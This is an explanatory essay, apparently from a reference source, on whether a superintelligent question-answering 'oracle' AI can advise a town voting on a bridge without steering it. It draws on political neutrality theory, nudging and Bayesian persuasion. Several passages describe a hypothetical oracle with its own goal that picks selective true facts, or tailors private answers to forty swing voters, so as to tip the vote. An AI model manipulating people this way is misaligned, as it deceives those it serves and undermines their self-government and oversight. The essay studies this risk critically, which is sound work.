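# Whether a superior advisor can answer human questions without steering the asker

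## The question and what a neutral answer could mean

An advisor may know far more than the people who consult it, both about their question and about how they will react to each possible answer. This situation is old, but it has become more important in artificial intelligence research because one proposal for keeping a very capable AI system safe is to have it answer questions and leave every decision to humans. Whether humans really make those decisions depends on how much the system's choice of answer can influence them. Even when an answer is entirely true, the advisor has chosen which facts to include, how to word them and which to put first.

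Suppose a self-governing town runs a ferry across a tidal river, and its residents will soon vote on whether to replace it with a bridge. They first ask a superintelligence, a system that outperforms humans at practically every intellectual task. The system has no vote, cannot build anything and has agreed to leave the decision to the town. It knows the riverbed, the price of steel and the state of the ferry's engine, and it can predict how each household would vote after reading any given paragraph. It could truthfully tell them that the bridge would cut the crossing from twenty-five minutes to four, that it would cost more in total than the ferry until its twenty-second year and less after that, that eleven people would lose their jobs, or that commuters from the city on the far bank would move in and push up rents. (All the figures are invented.) Nobody could read everything the system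 knows, so it has to give a short answer, and the town would approve or reject the bridge depending on which true facts that answer included.

### The oracle proposal

An AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions is called an oracle. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways to measure an oracle's accuracy, confine it physically and program it to only answer questions. They also considered how an oracle might exploit the psychological weaknesses of the people who talk to it. They concluded that oracles are probably safer than AI systems that are free to act.

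Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with other designs. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a "genie" carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next, while a "sovereign" pursues its objectives in the world without waiting for orders. The designs differ less in ultimate power than one might expect, because each could more or less do the work of the others. If an oracle supplies a blueprint and humans build from it, the world changes much as it would have under a genie. Restricting the system to answering questions leaves a human step between the answer and the action, which in the town is the vote.

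The restriction therefore limits the oracle's output channel but not the content of its answers. The LessWrong entry notes that an oracle with an output channel is not causally isolated from the world, and that a very intelligent one could have a deep impact through its answers alone. Grace raises a related difficulty about a well-meaning system that describes its plan before carrying it out, so that its owner can object. The future it has to describe is large and complicated and the conversation is short, so the system must summarize heavily. The owner will notice a subtle detail that would spoil the outcome only if the system points it out. The town depends on its oracle in the same way. If the rise in rents is what residents would most regret, they will hear of it in time only if the oracle includes it in its answer.

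### Influence and steering

The oracle's influence on the vote is not objectionable in itself. Influence is any difference an answer makes to the asker's decision, and if no possible answer could change anyone's vote, the town is wasting its time by asking. Suppose the riverbed is too soft to hold the piers and nobody in the town knows it. Any answer worth having would report this, and the residents would drop the bridge. Although the answer would have completely determined their decision, they would be right to thank the oracle, and nobody would have grounds to object.

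Steering is the narrower kind of influence that comes from the advisor's choice among answers that are equally true and equally responsive to the question. Let *A* be the set of such answers to the town's question, and let *D(a)* be the decision the town makes after hearing answer *a*.

- If *D(a)* is the same for every answer in *A*, the oracle cannot steer the decision, however much it might want to. The soft riverbed is a case of this kind.
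- If some answers in *A* lead to the bridge and others to the ferry, the oracle's pick settles the matter, whether or not the oracle cares how it comes out.

An advisor can steer in this sense without intending to, just as a cafeteria manager has to put some dish at the front of the line, whatever the manager hopes people will eat. How often a question leaves room for steering is an empirical matter that depends as much on the audience as on the facts. Few true and responsive answers would reverse the result in a town that favors the bridge four to one, but changing an answer's opening sentence might reverse it in a town split 51 to 49.

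Stating a fact can be enough to steer the asker. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who asks a language model what share of a budget should go to schools. If the model replies that the current share is 30%, it has only stated a fact, but the user may take the reply as an endorsement of that figure. "The ferry has crossed every day since 1911" could steer the town in the same way.

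The difficult word in the definition is "responsive". A surveyor can check whether a sentence about the cost of the bridge is true, but whether it responds to the question better than a sentence about rents depends on what the town wanted to know, which the town may never have settled. "Should we replace the ferry?" might be a request for a recommendation or for a list of consequences. The LessWrong entry distinguishes systems that answer "what ought we to do?" from systems that answer a more definite question, but notes that the two may be hard to tell apart. A broad reading of the question puts more answers in *A*, which gives the oracle more room to steer. Two people who disagree about whether it steered may therefore actually be disagreeing about what the town asked.

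### Neutral aim, neutral procedure, neutral effect

If an oracle might steer the people who consult it, the natural demand is that it be neutral. Political philosophers have argued for decades about neutrality in the state. Liberal neutrality is the view that the state should not take sides between its citizens' views of what makes a life worth living. The opposing view, perfectionism, allows the state to encourage valuable ways of life and discourage worthless ones. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, complains that the two camps often talk past each other. Critics object that every political arrangement advantages some ways of life, and defenders reply that they meant only the state's justifications to be neutral, not the consequences. Arguments about oracles can go wrong in the same way, so it helps to settle what neutrality means in advance.

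- **Neutral aim:** the advisor does not choose an answer for the decision it will produce.
- **Neutral procedure:** the answer comes from a rule that does not depend on which option the answer favours.
- **Neutral effect:** the asker decides as they would have decided under a stated baseline.

The labels go back to John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect in *Political Liberalism* (1993), though they need some adjustment to fit an advisor. In one formulation, quoted by Fisher and colleagues, Rawls's neutral state does nothing "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive doctrine over another. Lehning (1990), in *Liberalism and Capabilities*, reports a more demanding formulation from Rawls's work of 1988, in which the state ensures that all citizens have an equal opportunity to advance any permissible conception of the good. Only the formulation about intention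 carries over to neutral aim as defined above. Rawls also required that a neutral procedure be justifiable without appeal to any moral values, which is stricter than the town needs. The town may have moral reasons for the rule it wants the oracle to follow, as long as the rule itself doesn't depend on whether the bridge benefits.

An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Liberal Neutrality* (Patten, 2012) gives a political example, in which legislators establish the majority religion as the official one only because they expect the association to strengthen the state's authority. They have no opinion on whether the religion is true, so their aim is neutral between religions, yet many people would call the policy plainly non-neutral. Similarly, an oracle with no interest in the vote might have picked up, from thousands of engineering reports, the habit of opening with the advantages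 of whatever someone proposes to build. Its aim is neutral because it does not choose its answer to produce a particular decision, but its procedure is not, because the habit favours building things over leaving them alone. In a closely divided town, the effect may be to tip the vote towards building the bridge.

Conversely, a procedure can look neutral when the aim behind it is not. Suppose an oracle that wants the bridge announces that it will list the consequences in order of the money involved, largest first. The rule doesn't mention bridges or ferries, but the oracle picked it from several equally respectable rules because it foresaw that this order would make the bridge look best. If most residents had already decided to build, the effect would be neutral too, so a harmless outcome is poor evidence of a harmless aim.

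Even an oracle with a neutral aim and a neutral procedure may fail to have a neutral effect. In another of Patten's examples, a local authority opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Many residents want softball and get their games, but only a handful want cricket, and they never find enough people for a match. Something similar happens if the oracle gives the bridge and the ferry five sentences each. It can say in one sentence that the bridge saves twenty-one minutes per crossing, but five may not be enough to explain what it does for a town when neighbours stand on a ferry deck together twice a day. Patten calls this kind of equality neutrality of treatment, and compares it with a philanthropist who gives two projects the same sum of money instead of the sums that would make them equally successful. An oracle can likewise give each option equal space or equal persuasive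 force, but seldom both in one answer.

Most philosophers have given up on neutrality of effect as a goal for states. Tahzib sets out the usual argument that a state violates neutrality of effect if its laws advantage one conception of the good over another, and since every law is bound to do so, no state can be neutral in effect. Patten, following Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), adds that even the basic liberties fail this test, since people who are free to leave a boring or unpopular way of life tend to leave it. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, read Rawls as holding that neutral procedure, neutral aim and neutral effect cannot all hold together, but the argument they report, that educational institutions inevitably tilt the social climate, concerns only effect. It gives no reason to think that an advisor must choose between a neutral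 aim and a neutral procedure.

The argument against neutral effect is also weaker for a single vote than for a state. A legal system affects many ways of life over generations, and some will surely do worse under it than others. The town's question has only two outcomes, and many different answers may lead to the same one, so no general argument rules out an answer that leaves the decision as it would be under the baseline. Even for states, not everyone accepts the argument. Steven Wall argued in a 2001 article, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, that defenders of neutrality set neutral effect aside too quickly.

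Neutrality may come in degrees, as the philosopher Joseph Raz thought, although he rejected it as a principle for states. An answer that moves two voters in a hundred is closer to neutral than one that moves twenty, even if neither changes the result. Fisher and colleagues draw on Raz to propose eight ways for AI systems to approximate political neutrality, including refusing to answer and presenting every reasonable view. They evaluated nine language models on 7,314 political queries, and Dai and Xiao note that refusal scored 100% on safety but poorly on usefulness. Refusal isn't clearly neutral either. Fisher and colleagues point out that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side, which in the town would be the ferry, since it is already running.

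It is also hard to know whether an answer is neutral. An observer cannot fully discern the intent behind a decision, and its consequences are uncertain, though a superior oracle can forecast the effect of its answer far better than the residents can. Of the three properties, the town has the most hope of checking procedure, because the oracle can publish its rule and a suspicious resident can compare the rule with the answer.

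One could also object that asking for neutrality already takes a side, since the demand rests on values such as tolerance that not everyone shares. Patten answers this objection on behalf of the state, and his answer works for the town as well. He treats neutrality as "downstream" of other values. People have a claim to a fair opportunity to determine their own lives, and that claim, which is not itself neutral, gives the state a weighty reason to be neutral in certain matters, though stronger reasons can override it. On this view, the town wants a neutral oracle because it wants to govern itself, and that motive does not have to be neutral. The town may also decide that some things, such as a warning that the piers will not hold, matter more than the oracle's even-handedness.

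### The baseline problem

Calling an effect neutral is meaningless without a stated baseline. Patten's definition for the state measures effects "relative to an appropriate baseline", so the result depends on which baseline is appropriate. An accusation of steering also needs a stated baseline. Anyone who says the oracle tilted the vote by its choice of answer is comparing that vote with the one that would have followed if the oracle had done something else.

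The town has at least three candidates for a neutral baseline. Suppose that with no answer, the residents would keep the ferry, mostly out of habit. After a report from a typical human expert, such as a civil engineer who covers costs, crossing times and construction, they would vote for the bridge. With full information and a year to reflect, they would keep the ferry, because they would realize that the bridge would turn their town into a suburb, and most of them don't want to live in one. The oracle is choosing between two true answers of equal length. The town builds the bridge if it hears the cost answer, which deals with money and travel time, but keeps the ferry if it hears the commuter answer, which gives half its space to newcomers and rents.

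| Baseline | Decision under that baseline | Cost answer (town builds the bridge) | Commuter answer (town keeps the ferry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | Keep the ferry | Changes the decision | Leaves it unchanged |
| Typical expert's answer | Build the bridge | Leaves it unchanged | Changes the decision |
| Full information and time to reflect | Keep the ferry | Changes the decision | Leaves it unchanged |

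Someone who takes the engineer as the standard will accept the cost answer and will accuse an oracle that gives the commuter answer of steering the town away from its bridge. Someone who takes full information as the standard will make the reverse accusation. They can agree on every fact about the river, the money and the voters and still disagree about which answer steers the town.

The no-answer baseline is the easiest to understand and the least useful. It measures influence, so it counts reporting a soft riverbed as a departure from neutrality. It also treats the ferry as the natural default, when the ferry is there only because an earlier meeting voted for it. And because it compares only results, the commuter answer passes in the table, even though residents who keep the ferry after thinking about suburbs have reached their decision very differently from residents who keep it out of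 habit.

A town could actually use the expert baseline. It could hire the engineer, give half the residents the engineer's report and the other half the oracle's answer, and compare how they would vote. But human experts steer too. An engineer, an economist and the ferry's captain would write three different reports, and whoever decides which of them is typical builds that profession's slant into the standard. A more serious problem is that if the oracle's answer must always lead to the same vote as the engineer's report, the oracle's extra knowledge can never change the outcome, even though that knowledge was the reason for consulting it.

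Full information is the most attractive standard in principle because it is based on the decision the residents would reach by their own judgment. But nobody can observe what they would decide after a year with everything the oracle knows. Only the oracle could estimate it, so the town would have to trust the oracle for the standard by which it judges the oracle. The standard also may not yield a single decision, since the residents might decide differently depending on the order in which they learned the information.

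Under this baseline, neutral effect also conflicts with neutral aim. To bring the town to the decision it would make if fully informed, the oracle has to work out which paragraph will make the residents keep the ferry and send that one, so it is choosing its answer for the decision the answer will produce. Such an oracle is a better advisor than one that lobbies, because it serves the residents' considered judgment and no wish of its own. But it would still be leading the residents to a decision it had computed for them, and they couldn't tell whether it had computed correctly.

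### Advisors with and without goals of their own

Suppose the oracle wants the bridge, perhaps because it would carry a power line to the oracle's own data centre. Then it searches *A* for an answer that gets the bridge built. It never has to lie, and the better it understands the residents, the less it has to adjust its answer. The problem here is the oracle's motive, and researchers have proposed oracle designs that would remove the incentive to steer.

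An honest advisor with no goals of its own is a different case, though "no goals" needs defining. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in a passage that Grace quotes that an oracle needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to pick the right answer out of all possible responses. The LessWrong entry describes an extreme case, an oracle that turns all the matter around it into computing hardware to answer more accurately. That danger concerns what an oracle might do besides answering. For the town's purposes, an advisor without goals of its own can be one that tries to answer well and has no preference between the bridge and the ferry.

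The harder question concerns this honest advisor. The town's complaint against the lobbying oracle is about its interest in the bridge, and removing that interest would meet the complaint. The honest oracle has no such interest, but it still knows that the cost answer will bring the bridge and that the commuter answer will keep the ferry. It has to send something, and having no preference between the two outcomes doesn't help it choose which answer to send.

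## The argument that no presentation is neutral

The honest oracle is in much the same position as someone who lays out food for other people to choose from. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discussed that position in their defence of nudges, which predictably change what people choose while leaving every option open and easy to take. They argue that no way of arranging a choice is neutral. If the same is true of answers, any answer the oracle gives will influence the town's vote, and the town can only decide in which direction.

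### The cafeteria case

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of the dishes they meet early in the line. She could arrange the dishes in the way she thinks would make customers best off, arrange them at random, arrange them to make customers as obese as possible, or give customers what she thinks they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would defend the random order or the fattening one. They think the last option is harder than it looks, because if the order largely determines what customers take, customers may have no earlier preference for her to follow.

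The argument has five steps:

1. The director has to display the food in some order.
2. Every order affects what customers take.
3. So she will influence their choices whatever she does.
4. If she will influence them anyway, it is better to do so for their good than at random or to their harm.
5. So she may arrange the food for the customers' good.

Applied to oracles, the argument is that an oracle has to send some answer and every answer affects the vote, so it may as well send the one that is best for the town.

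Refusing to arrange the options still influences the choice. Sunstein and Thaler consider an employer who sets no default for the company pension plan and makes every employee decide. More employees join than under a plan they have to opt into, but fewer than under one that enrols them automatically, so forcing a decision also affects enrolment. An oracle that refuses to answer influences the choice too, since its silence helps the ferry.

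There is strong evidence that the way options are arranged affects what people choose. In one study that Sunstein and Thaler report, initial enrolment in a pension plan rose from 49% to 86% when employees had to opt out instead of opting in. They also describe a natural experiment in car insurance. New Jersey's default policy was cheap and gave drivers no right to sue, while Pennsylvania's cost more and included the full right. Drivers in both states could switch. Only about 20% of New Jersey's drivers acquired the full right to sue, but 75% of Pennsylvania's kept it. Attitudes to lawsuits are unlikely to have differed that much between the two states.

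Still, the claim that "every order affects what customers take" is too strong. Sunstein and Thaler claim only that people lack settled preferences within a certain range, and they concede that no arrangement would persuade most employees to save 99% of their income. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015) add in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging* that some arrangements can be neutral, and that making more of them neutral might be a worthwhile policy in itself. The argument also does not apply to cases like the soft riverbed, where every true answer would lead to the same vote.

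### Which claim is inevitable

In *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, Ivanković and Moles (2025) complain that defenders of nudging have treated the claims that nudging, paternalism and choice architecture are inevitable as almost interchangeable. They distinguish these three claims from one another and from the simpler claim that settings influence people.

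| What is supposed to be inevitable | What it means | Can the director avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | The setting affects what people choose | No |
| Choice architecture | Someone who knows how the setting affects choices arranges it | Only if she doesn't know the effects |
| Nudging | Someone arranges the setting to make people better off by their own standards, and keeps the other options easy to take | Yes, for example by moving the desserts to a distant counter |
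| Paternalism | Someone arranges the setting for the choosers' own good | Yes, for example by maximizing profit |

Sunstein and Thaler conclude that paternalism is inevitable by using the word in two senses. They define a policy as paternalistic if it tries to make choosers better off, but when they argue that nobody can avoid paternalism, they mean only that nobody can avoid affecting people's choices. The cafeteria director inevitably affects what people choose, but she can easily do so without trying to improve their diet.

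The term "choice architecture" is similarly ambiguous. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, insists that choice architecture "cannot be wished away", since every shop has a layout and every menu has an order. Critics can agree with him if the term covers any setting at all. But if it covers only arrangements made by someone who knows their effects, whether choice architecture is inevitable depends on what the person in charge knows.

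### The critics' reply

Critics object to planned influence. *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes a 2010 essay by the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who hold that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", even where an unplanned setting would have distorted people's choices just as strongly. They find a government that flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for viewers to notice more alarming than a law that makes drivers wear seat belts, because a driver who grudgingly buckles up has still chosen for herself among the options left to her. They accept that even honest persuasion may succeed through a soft smile or an air of authority, but someone who tries to persuade with facts and valid arguments has a different aim from someone who exploits inattention.

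Till Grüne-Yanoff argued in 2012 that a government cannot stop influencing its citizens but can refrain from designing that influence. It thereby avoids what Ivanković and Moles, reporting his view, call a morally suspect relationship with them. On this view, only the lobbying oracle would wrong the town, even if it and the honest oracle sent the same paragraph.

Hausman and Welch also concede that shaping people's choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable. It therefore matters a great deal whether an advisor can avoid *intentional* shaping, and Grill (2014), in *Expanding the Nudge*, thinks that it often can. A park designer could choose between plans on cost and beauty alone. The designer may foresee that a Zen garden may encourage meditation and an open lawn may encourage games, but need not count these effects for or against either plan. An oracle might likewise choose its answer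 only for accuracy and clarity.

The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell disputed an earlier step in the argument, claiming in 2005 that settings influence people only as long as people remain subject to irrational influences. He added that simply asking people to give reasons for a choice can weaken the effect of describing its results as gains or losses. Ivanković and Moles answer with the example of Jeff, a high-school student whose cafeteria puts up posters about how food displays influence students, and whose staff urge him to think about his reasons. Jeff does so until exams and his social life take up his attention, and then the layout starts to influence him again. Nobody has enough attention to reflect carefully in every setting, so any layout will go on influencing some of the people who pass through it.

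This answer is less convincing for the town than for the cafeteria. A vote on a bridge comes perhaps once in a generation, and many residents will think harder about it than Jeff does about lunch. But careful thought protects them only against influences that depend on carelessness. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) argues that people can reason well while being nudged, and that this creates another danger, because a designer can use their good reasoning to serve the designer's ends. A resident who studies the cost answer all weekend may reason faultlessly from true figures to choosing the bridge, without learning what the commuter answer would have added.

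### Carolyn, Bill and James

Ivanković and Moles defend a narrower version of the inevitability argument that depends on what the person in charge can predict. They borrow their main character, Carolyn, from Thaler and Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008). She manages a cafeteria and can predict how customers will respond to each possible layout, including the one she would get by changing nothing. One customer recognizes her layout from a magazine as one that promotes healthy eating, and complains that she is manipulating him. Carolyn replies that she had to pick some layout and had a fairly good idea of what each would lead people to eat, so she can hardly be at fault merely for picking one whose effect she knew.

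Naïve Bill has spent one week at "Heuristics School" and knows how one cafeteria layout affects what customers eat. If he takes over a cafeteria and uses that layout, the customer has a fair complaint, because Bill could have used another layout whose effect he didn't know. Carolyn and Bill both control the layout, but controlling what customers eat also requires knowing the layout's effect. Carolyn always knows it, while Bill knows it only when he uses the one layout he learned about.

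The customer then organizes a protest, and Carolyn loses her job. The remaining staff, who know nothing about behaviour, happen to lay out the food almost exactly as she did. Later the cafeteria hires James, who knows as much about behaviour as Carolyn. He foresees the layout's effects, approves of them and leaves it alone. Ivanković and Moles find no moral difference between James's inaction and Carolyn's action, and think the customer has the same grounds for complaint against both managers, if he has any. They conclude that whoever can reliably predict the effects of every available layout controls the outcome, even by leaving things as they are. A layout is therefore no better just because nobody designed it.

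Carolyn's predictions need not be perfect, but she needs a good record of telling which dish a change will help most and which it will hurt most. In a community of meat eaters, for example, she might put a vegan dish in the second most prominent spot because diners would notice the push and resist it if the dish were in the most prominent one. Whether someone is in Carolyn's position also depends on the number of options. A prison warden who has only green and red paint, and knows that one color calms prisoners and the other makes them aggressive, is in her position without being an expert. Bridget, who can predict the effects of many layouts but not all of them, is not, because she can still choose a layout whose effect she doesn't know.

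### Acting and allowing, intending and foreseeing

A critic could accept all these stories and still deny that leaving a layout alone is morally close to creating it. James looks as accountable as Carolyn, but that is partly because of his job. Suppose a visiting psychologist can predict the layout's effects as well as James can, and could easily move the fruit bowl while nobody is looking. If she leaves it where it is, few people would hold her accountable for what the customers eat. Ivanković and Moles hold Carolyn accountable because she can predict the effects, and so cause or prevent them, but that seems equally true of the psychologist. More plausibly, a person must also have some responsibility for the layout to be accountable for its effects.

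This objection barely helps the oracle. The town asked the question, so answering it is the oracle's job. An answer also has no earlier version that the oracle could leave in place. Ivanković and Moles think their case is strongest where someone creates a setting from scratch, as with a new building, because the difference between action and inaction doesn't arise there. Every paragraph the oracle writes is new, so the difference matters only when the oracle considers giving no answer. Even then, Grill would ask it to justify not answering. He argues that in environments people have designed for one another, leaving a setting unchanged needs as much justification as changing it, provided the change would cost nothing.

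It is harder to accept that foreseeing an effect is morally close to intending it. Ivanković and Moles support this claim with experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, in which people often judged a harm that someone had merely foreseen as if that person had intended it. They acknowledge in a note that people usually did not judge foreseen benefits in the same way. This is a problem for them, because if certainty about an effect made foreseeing it close to intending it, the same should be true of benefits. The residents also disagree about whether the bridge would be a benefit. If they judge as Knobe's subjects did, ferry supporters will tend to think that the oracle intended the bridge, and bridge supporters will tend to see it as a side effect of a clear answer.

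Ivanković and Moles also quote the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who writes that once people understand how settings affect choice, "intentionality is forced, in a sense". They can no longer claim ignorance of those effects. But an advisor can know what an answer will do without choosing it for that reason. One test is whether the oracle would have sent the same answer if the predicted effects of its two answers had been swapped. It would have if it was looking for the clearest answer, but not if it wants the bridge.

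This difference matters to the town in practice. If it asks fifty questions over ten years, an oracle that chooses answers for their effects can tip every close vote in the direction it prefers. One that chooses for clarity will also tip some close votes, but without trying to, and the effects may point in different directions. They could still favour one side overall if the oracle's idea of clarity does, as the habit of opening with advantages favours building.

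Foresight does make the oracle accountable, though. Ivanković and Moles discuss a cafeteria manager who could prominently display iron-supplemented food, which would benefit most customers but could seriously harm those with haemochromatosis, a condition in which iron builds up in the organs. If the manager knows this, not intending the harm is a poor excuse. Similarly, an oracle that can predict everything can still aim to be neutral, but if it foresees that its clearest answer will lead the town into something the residents would bitterly regret, its neutral aim doesn't relieve it of responsibility for the result.

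### An oracle that can predict each resident

Carolyn can predict only what her customers will do as a group. Ivanković and Moles compare her to casino designers, who can arrange things so that most gamblers lose money but cannot tell whether a particular gambler will pull the lever. To predict what the complaining customer would eat, Carolyn would have to know his tastes and values intimately.

Suppose a thousand residents will vote on a bridge, and 520 of them would support it after reading the cost answer but only 480 after reading the commuter answer. If nobody switches in the opposite direction, forty people decide the vote. Someone with Carolyn's skill could know that the commuter answer lowers support for the bridge by about four percentage points. A superior oracle could also know the forty names and which sentence will change each person's mind. An oracle that knew this couldn't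 honestly tell the forty, as Carolyn can tell her customer, that it had no idea what they would choose.

If the residents consult the oracle privately, it could give each of the forty whichever true answer would move that person. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff discuss Sunstein's suggestion that nudges could be personalized to push people in different directions according to their own preferences. They note that this requires a lot of information about people, including people who would rather not give it. A superior oracle may be able to infer much of that information from the questions people ask.

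Ivanković and Moles apply their argument only to a limited number of cases, since human experts can seldom predict the effects of everything they might do. It works best for cafeterias and default rules, where the options are few and their effects fairly stable. An oracle that could predict the response to any paragraph would be in Carolyn's position every time it answered a question. As it learned more about the residents, there would be fewer answers whose effects it could honestly claim not to know. In a note, Ivanković and Moles mention that artificial intelligence might one day eliminate the role of choice architect, but a superior oracle seems more likely to take over that role.

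Residents could also object to the oracle having this power, even if it uses it blamelessly. *The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt 2017) describes critics who think that inconspicuous influence is hard to bring under individual or democratic control, and that a government with far-reaching power to nudge therefore holds uncontrolled power over its citizens. Carolyn's defence that she had to pick some layout does not answer this objection, because the cafeteria could have hired somebody else.

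### An advisor kept ignorant of its effects

The town might therefore prefer an advisor more like Bill. Ivanković and Moles concede that keeping experts out of the job, or randomizing the layout, would sometimes defeat their argument, though they think the drawbacks would usually be too great. They expect experts to become harder to keep out as knowledge of behaviour spreads, and if some expertise will get in anyway, they would prefer Carolyn to Bill. An AI system might be easier to keep ignorant than a human manager, because its builders could try to teach it about rivers, steel and accounts but not about how people react to what they read. But a system that can write clearly for human readers has probably already learned a good deal about them.

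If the builders succeeded, the oracle's aim would be neutral, but it could still steer the asker by accident, as the staff who replaced Carolyn did when they unknowingly reproduced her layout. If it happened to send the answer about cost, nobody, including the oracle, would know that a different true answer would have kept the ferry.

An oracle that knew nothing about the residents would also give them worse answers. To explain the cost well, it has to anticipate that readers may confuse the yearly cost with the total. To decide whether to mention rents, it has to know that most residents don't want to live in a suburb. The town could try to let the oracle know what residents will understand but not how they will vote. This would be hard because people's votes depend largely on what they believe after reading the answer and on what they care about, and an oracle that knows both can work out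 the vote. If the town withholds what residents care about, the oracle may never mention the rents.

Deliberate ignorance is also less innocent than Bill's. Grill points out that once designers know that behavioural findings exist, they must newly decide whether to use them or actively avoid them. Bill had not learned enough to face that decision about most layouts. Builders who keep an oracle ignorant have made that decision for the town, and they share the blame for any misunderstanding that a better-informed answer would have prevented. The ignorance must also be genuine to count as innocent. Ivanković and Moles note that an official who employs several Carolyns is in the same position as Carolyn, because the official can draw on what they know. An oracle would be no more innocent than that official if one of its components held a detailed model of the residents, even if it seldom consulted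 that component.

One account of manipulation makes ignorance look even less promising. Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that manipulation is negligent influence. On his view, manipulators do not choose their method of influence for its potential to reveal reasons to the people they influence. An advisor could therefore manipulate the town without wanting any particular result, by not caring whether its answer helps residents see the reasons for and against the bridge. An ignorant oracle can avoid this carelessness by looking for the plainest explanation available, but it will often fail to find the one that would make those reasons clear to these particular residents.

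### How strongly an answer steers, and towards what

Even if no answer is perfectly neutral, some answers steer much less than others. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff divide nudges into those that trigger mental shortcuts, those that block them, and those that simply inform. Most ethical objections concern the first kind. Hausman and Welch worry less about cooling-off periods, which counteract hasty decisions without favouring either option. Ivanković and Moles point out that a planned layout can even influence people less than the unplanned one it replaces, as when Carolyn moves desserts that customers on a diet had found hard to resist. Sunstein insists that choice architecture is inevitable, but he thinks its designers can aspire to neutrality between religions, between men and women, and across political views.

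The argument also doesn't settle which way the oracle may steer. Kniess (2021), in *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture*, separates the claim that influence is inevitable from the welfarist claim that governments should promote whatever people think would make their lives go well. Without the welfarist claim, the fact that the director will influence people anyway doesn't seem to show that she may do it for their good. She could just as well use the order of the dishes to protect other people or provide some public good. Ivanković and Moles agree that their own version of the argument doesn't settle the direction of influence.

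Pedersen (2022) goes further in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, arguing that because choice architects contribute to people's choices whatever they do, they may consider which choices they are promoting, and that whether to contribute is often legitimately theirs to decide. That may be true of a cafeteria manager, but it is much more doubtful for an oracle that has agreed to leave the decision to the town. An election official has to print the candidates' names in some order and may know that voters favour the name at the top, but it doesn't follow that the official may put the best candidate there.

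An oracle also can't easily use the residents' later approval to justify steering them. Kniess argues that a setting can shape what people want as well as what they choose, since someone who eats for years in a cafeteria that hides the burgers may come to like burgers less. He quotes Sunstein's admission that choice architects "might be engineering the very judgment from which they are claiming authority". If the oracle steers the town towards the bridge, most residents may be glad of it in twenty years, partly because the bridge will have changed what they enjoy and who lives there, but they may be just as glad of the ferry if the oracle steers them towards keeping it.

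## Choosing which truths to tell and which to leave out

Before an oracle can word an answer, it has to choose what the answer will contain. Suppose ten true facts bear on the bridge, five for it and five against, and the town meeting has time to hear three. (These facts are invented too.)

| For the bridge | Against the bridge |
|---|---|
| The crossing would take four minutes instead of twenty-five | Eleven people would lose their jobs |
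| After its twenty-second year, the bridge would have cost less in total than the ferry | Until its twenty-second year, it would have cost more |
| Ambulances could cross at night, when the ferry is moored | Commuters would move in and push up rents |
| The ferry will need a new engine within three years | Building work would close the harbour for two summers |
| Shops would gain customers from the far bank | Neighbours would no longer meet on the ferry deck twice a day |

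If five of ten true facts favor the bridge and five count against it, an oracle can choose three of them in 120 ways. Ten of these selections contain only facts for the bridge, and ten contain only facts against it. The other hundred are mixed, but each has two facts on one side and one on the other because three is an odd number. An oracle that chose its three facts at random would still give a wholly one-sided answer one time in six.

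The more the oracle knows, the more selections it can choose from. With a hundred facts, it could choose three in 161,700 ways, even ignoring their order. The tally of five against five also depends on how someone divided and labelled the facts. The two facts about total cost are halves of one sentence, and an oracle that kept them together would have nine facts, one of them neutral. Rising rents count against the bridge for a tenant but may be a point in its favour for a landlord.

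Residents can partly protect themselves by remembering that the oracle chose which facts to tell them. Suppose a resident thinks that any number of the ten facts, from zero to ten, is equally likely to favour the bridge. She then hears three facts, all in favour. If she assumes they were drawn at random, she should expect about 8.6 of the ten to favour it. If she knows that the oracle wants the bridge and reports favourable facts whenever it has them, she learns only that at least three exist, and her estimate drops to 6.5, closer to the true number of five.

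### A listener who knows what the advisor is doing

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that an advisor can steer even a perfectly rational listener who knows exactly what the advisor is doing. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without further evidence she always acquits.

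The prosecutor may choose what to investigate, but the law makes him report the full outcome. A perfect investigation would expose every guilty defendant and clear every innocent one, and the judge would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best choice is a worse test. It always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but it also points to guilt for three in seven of the innocent. The chance that it points to guilt is

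0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6,

and the chance that a defendant is guilty, given that result, is

0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

That is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent. The possibilities compare as follows for every hundred defendants:

| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Total convictions | Correct verdicts |
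|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect test | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's test | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |

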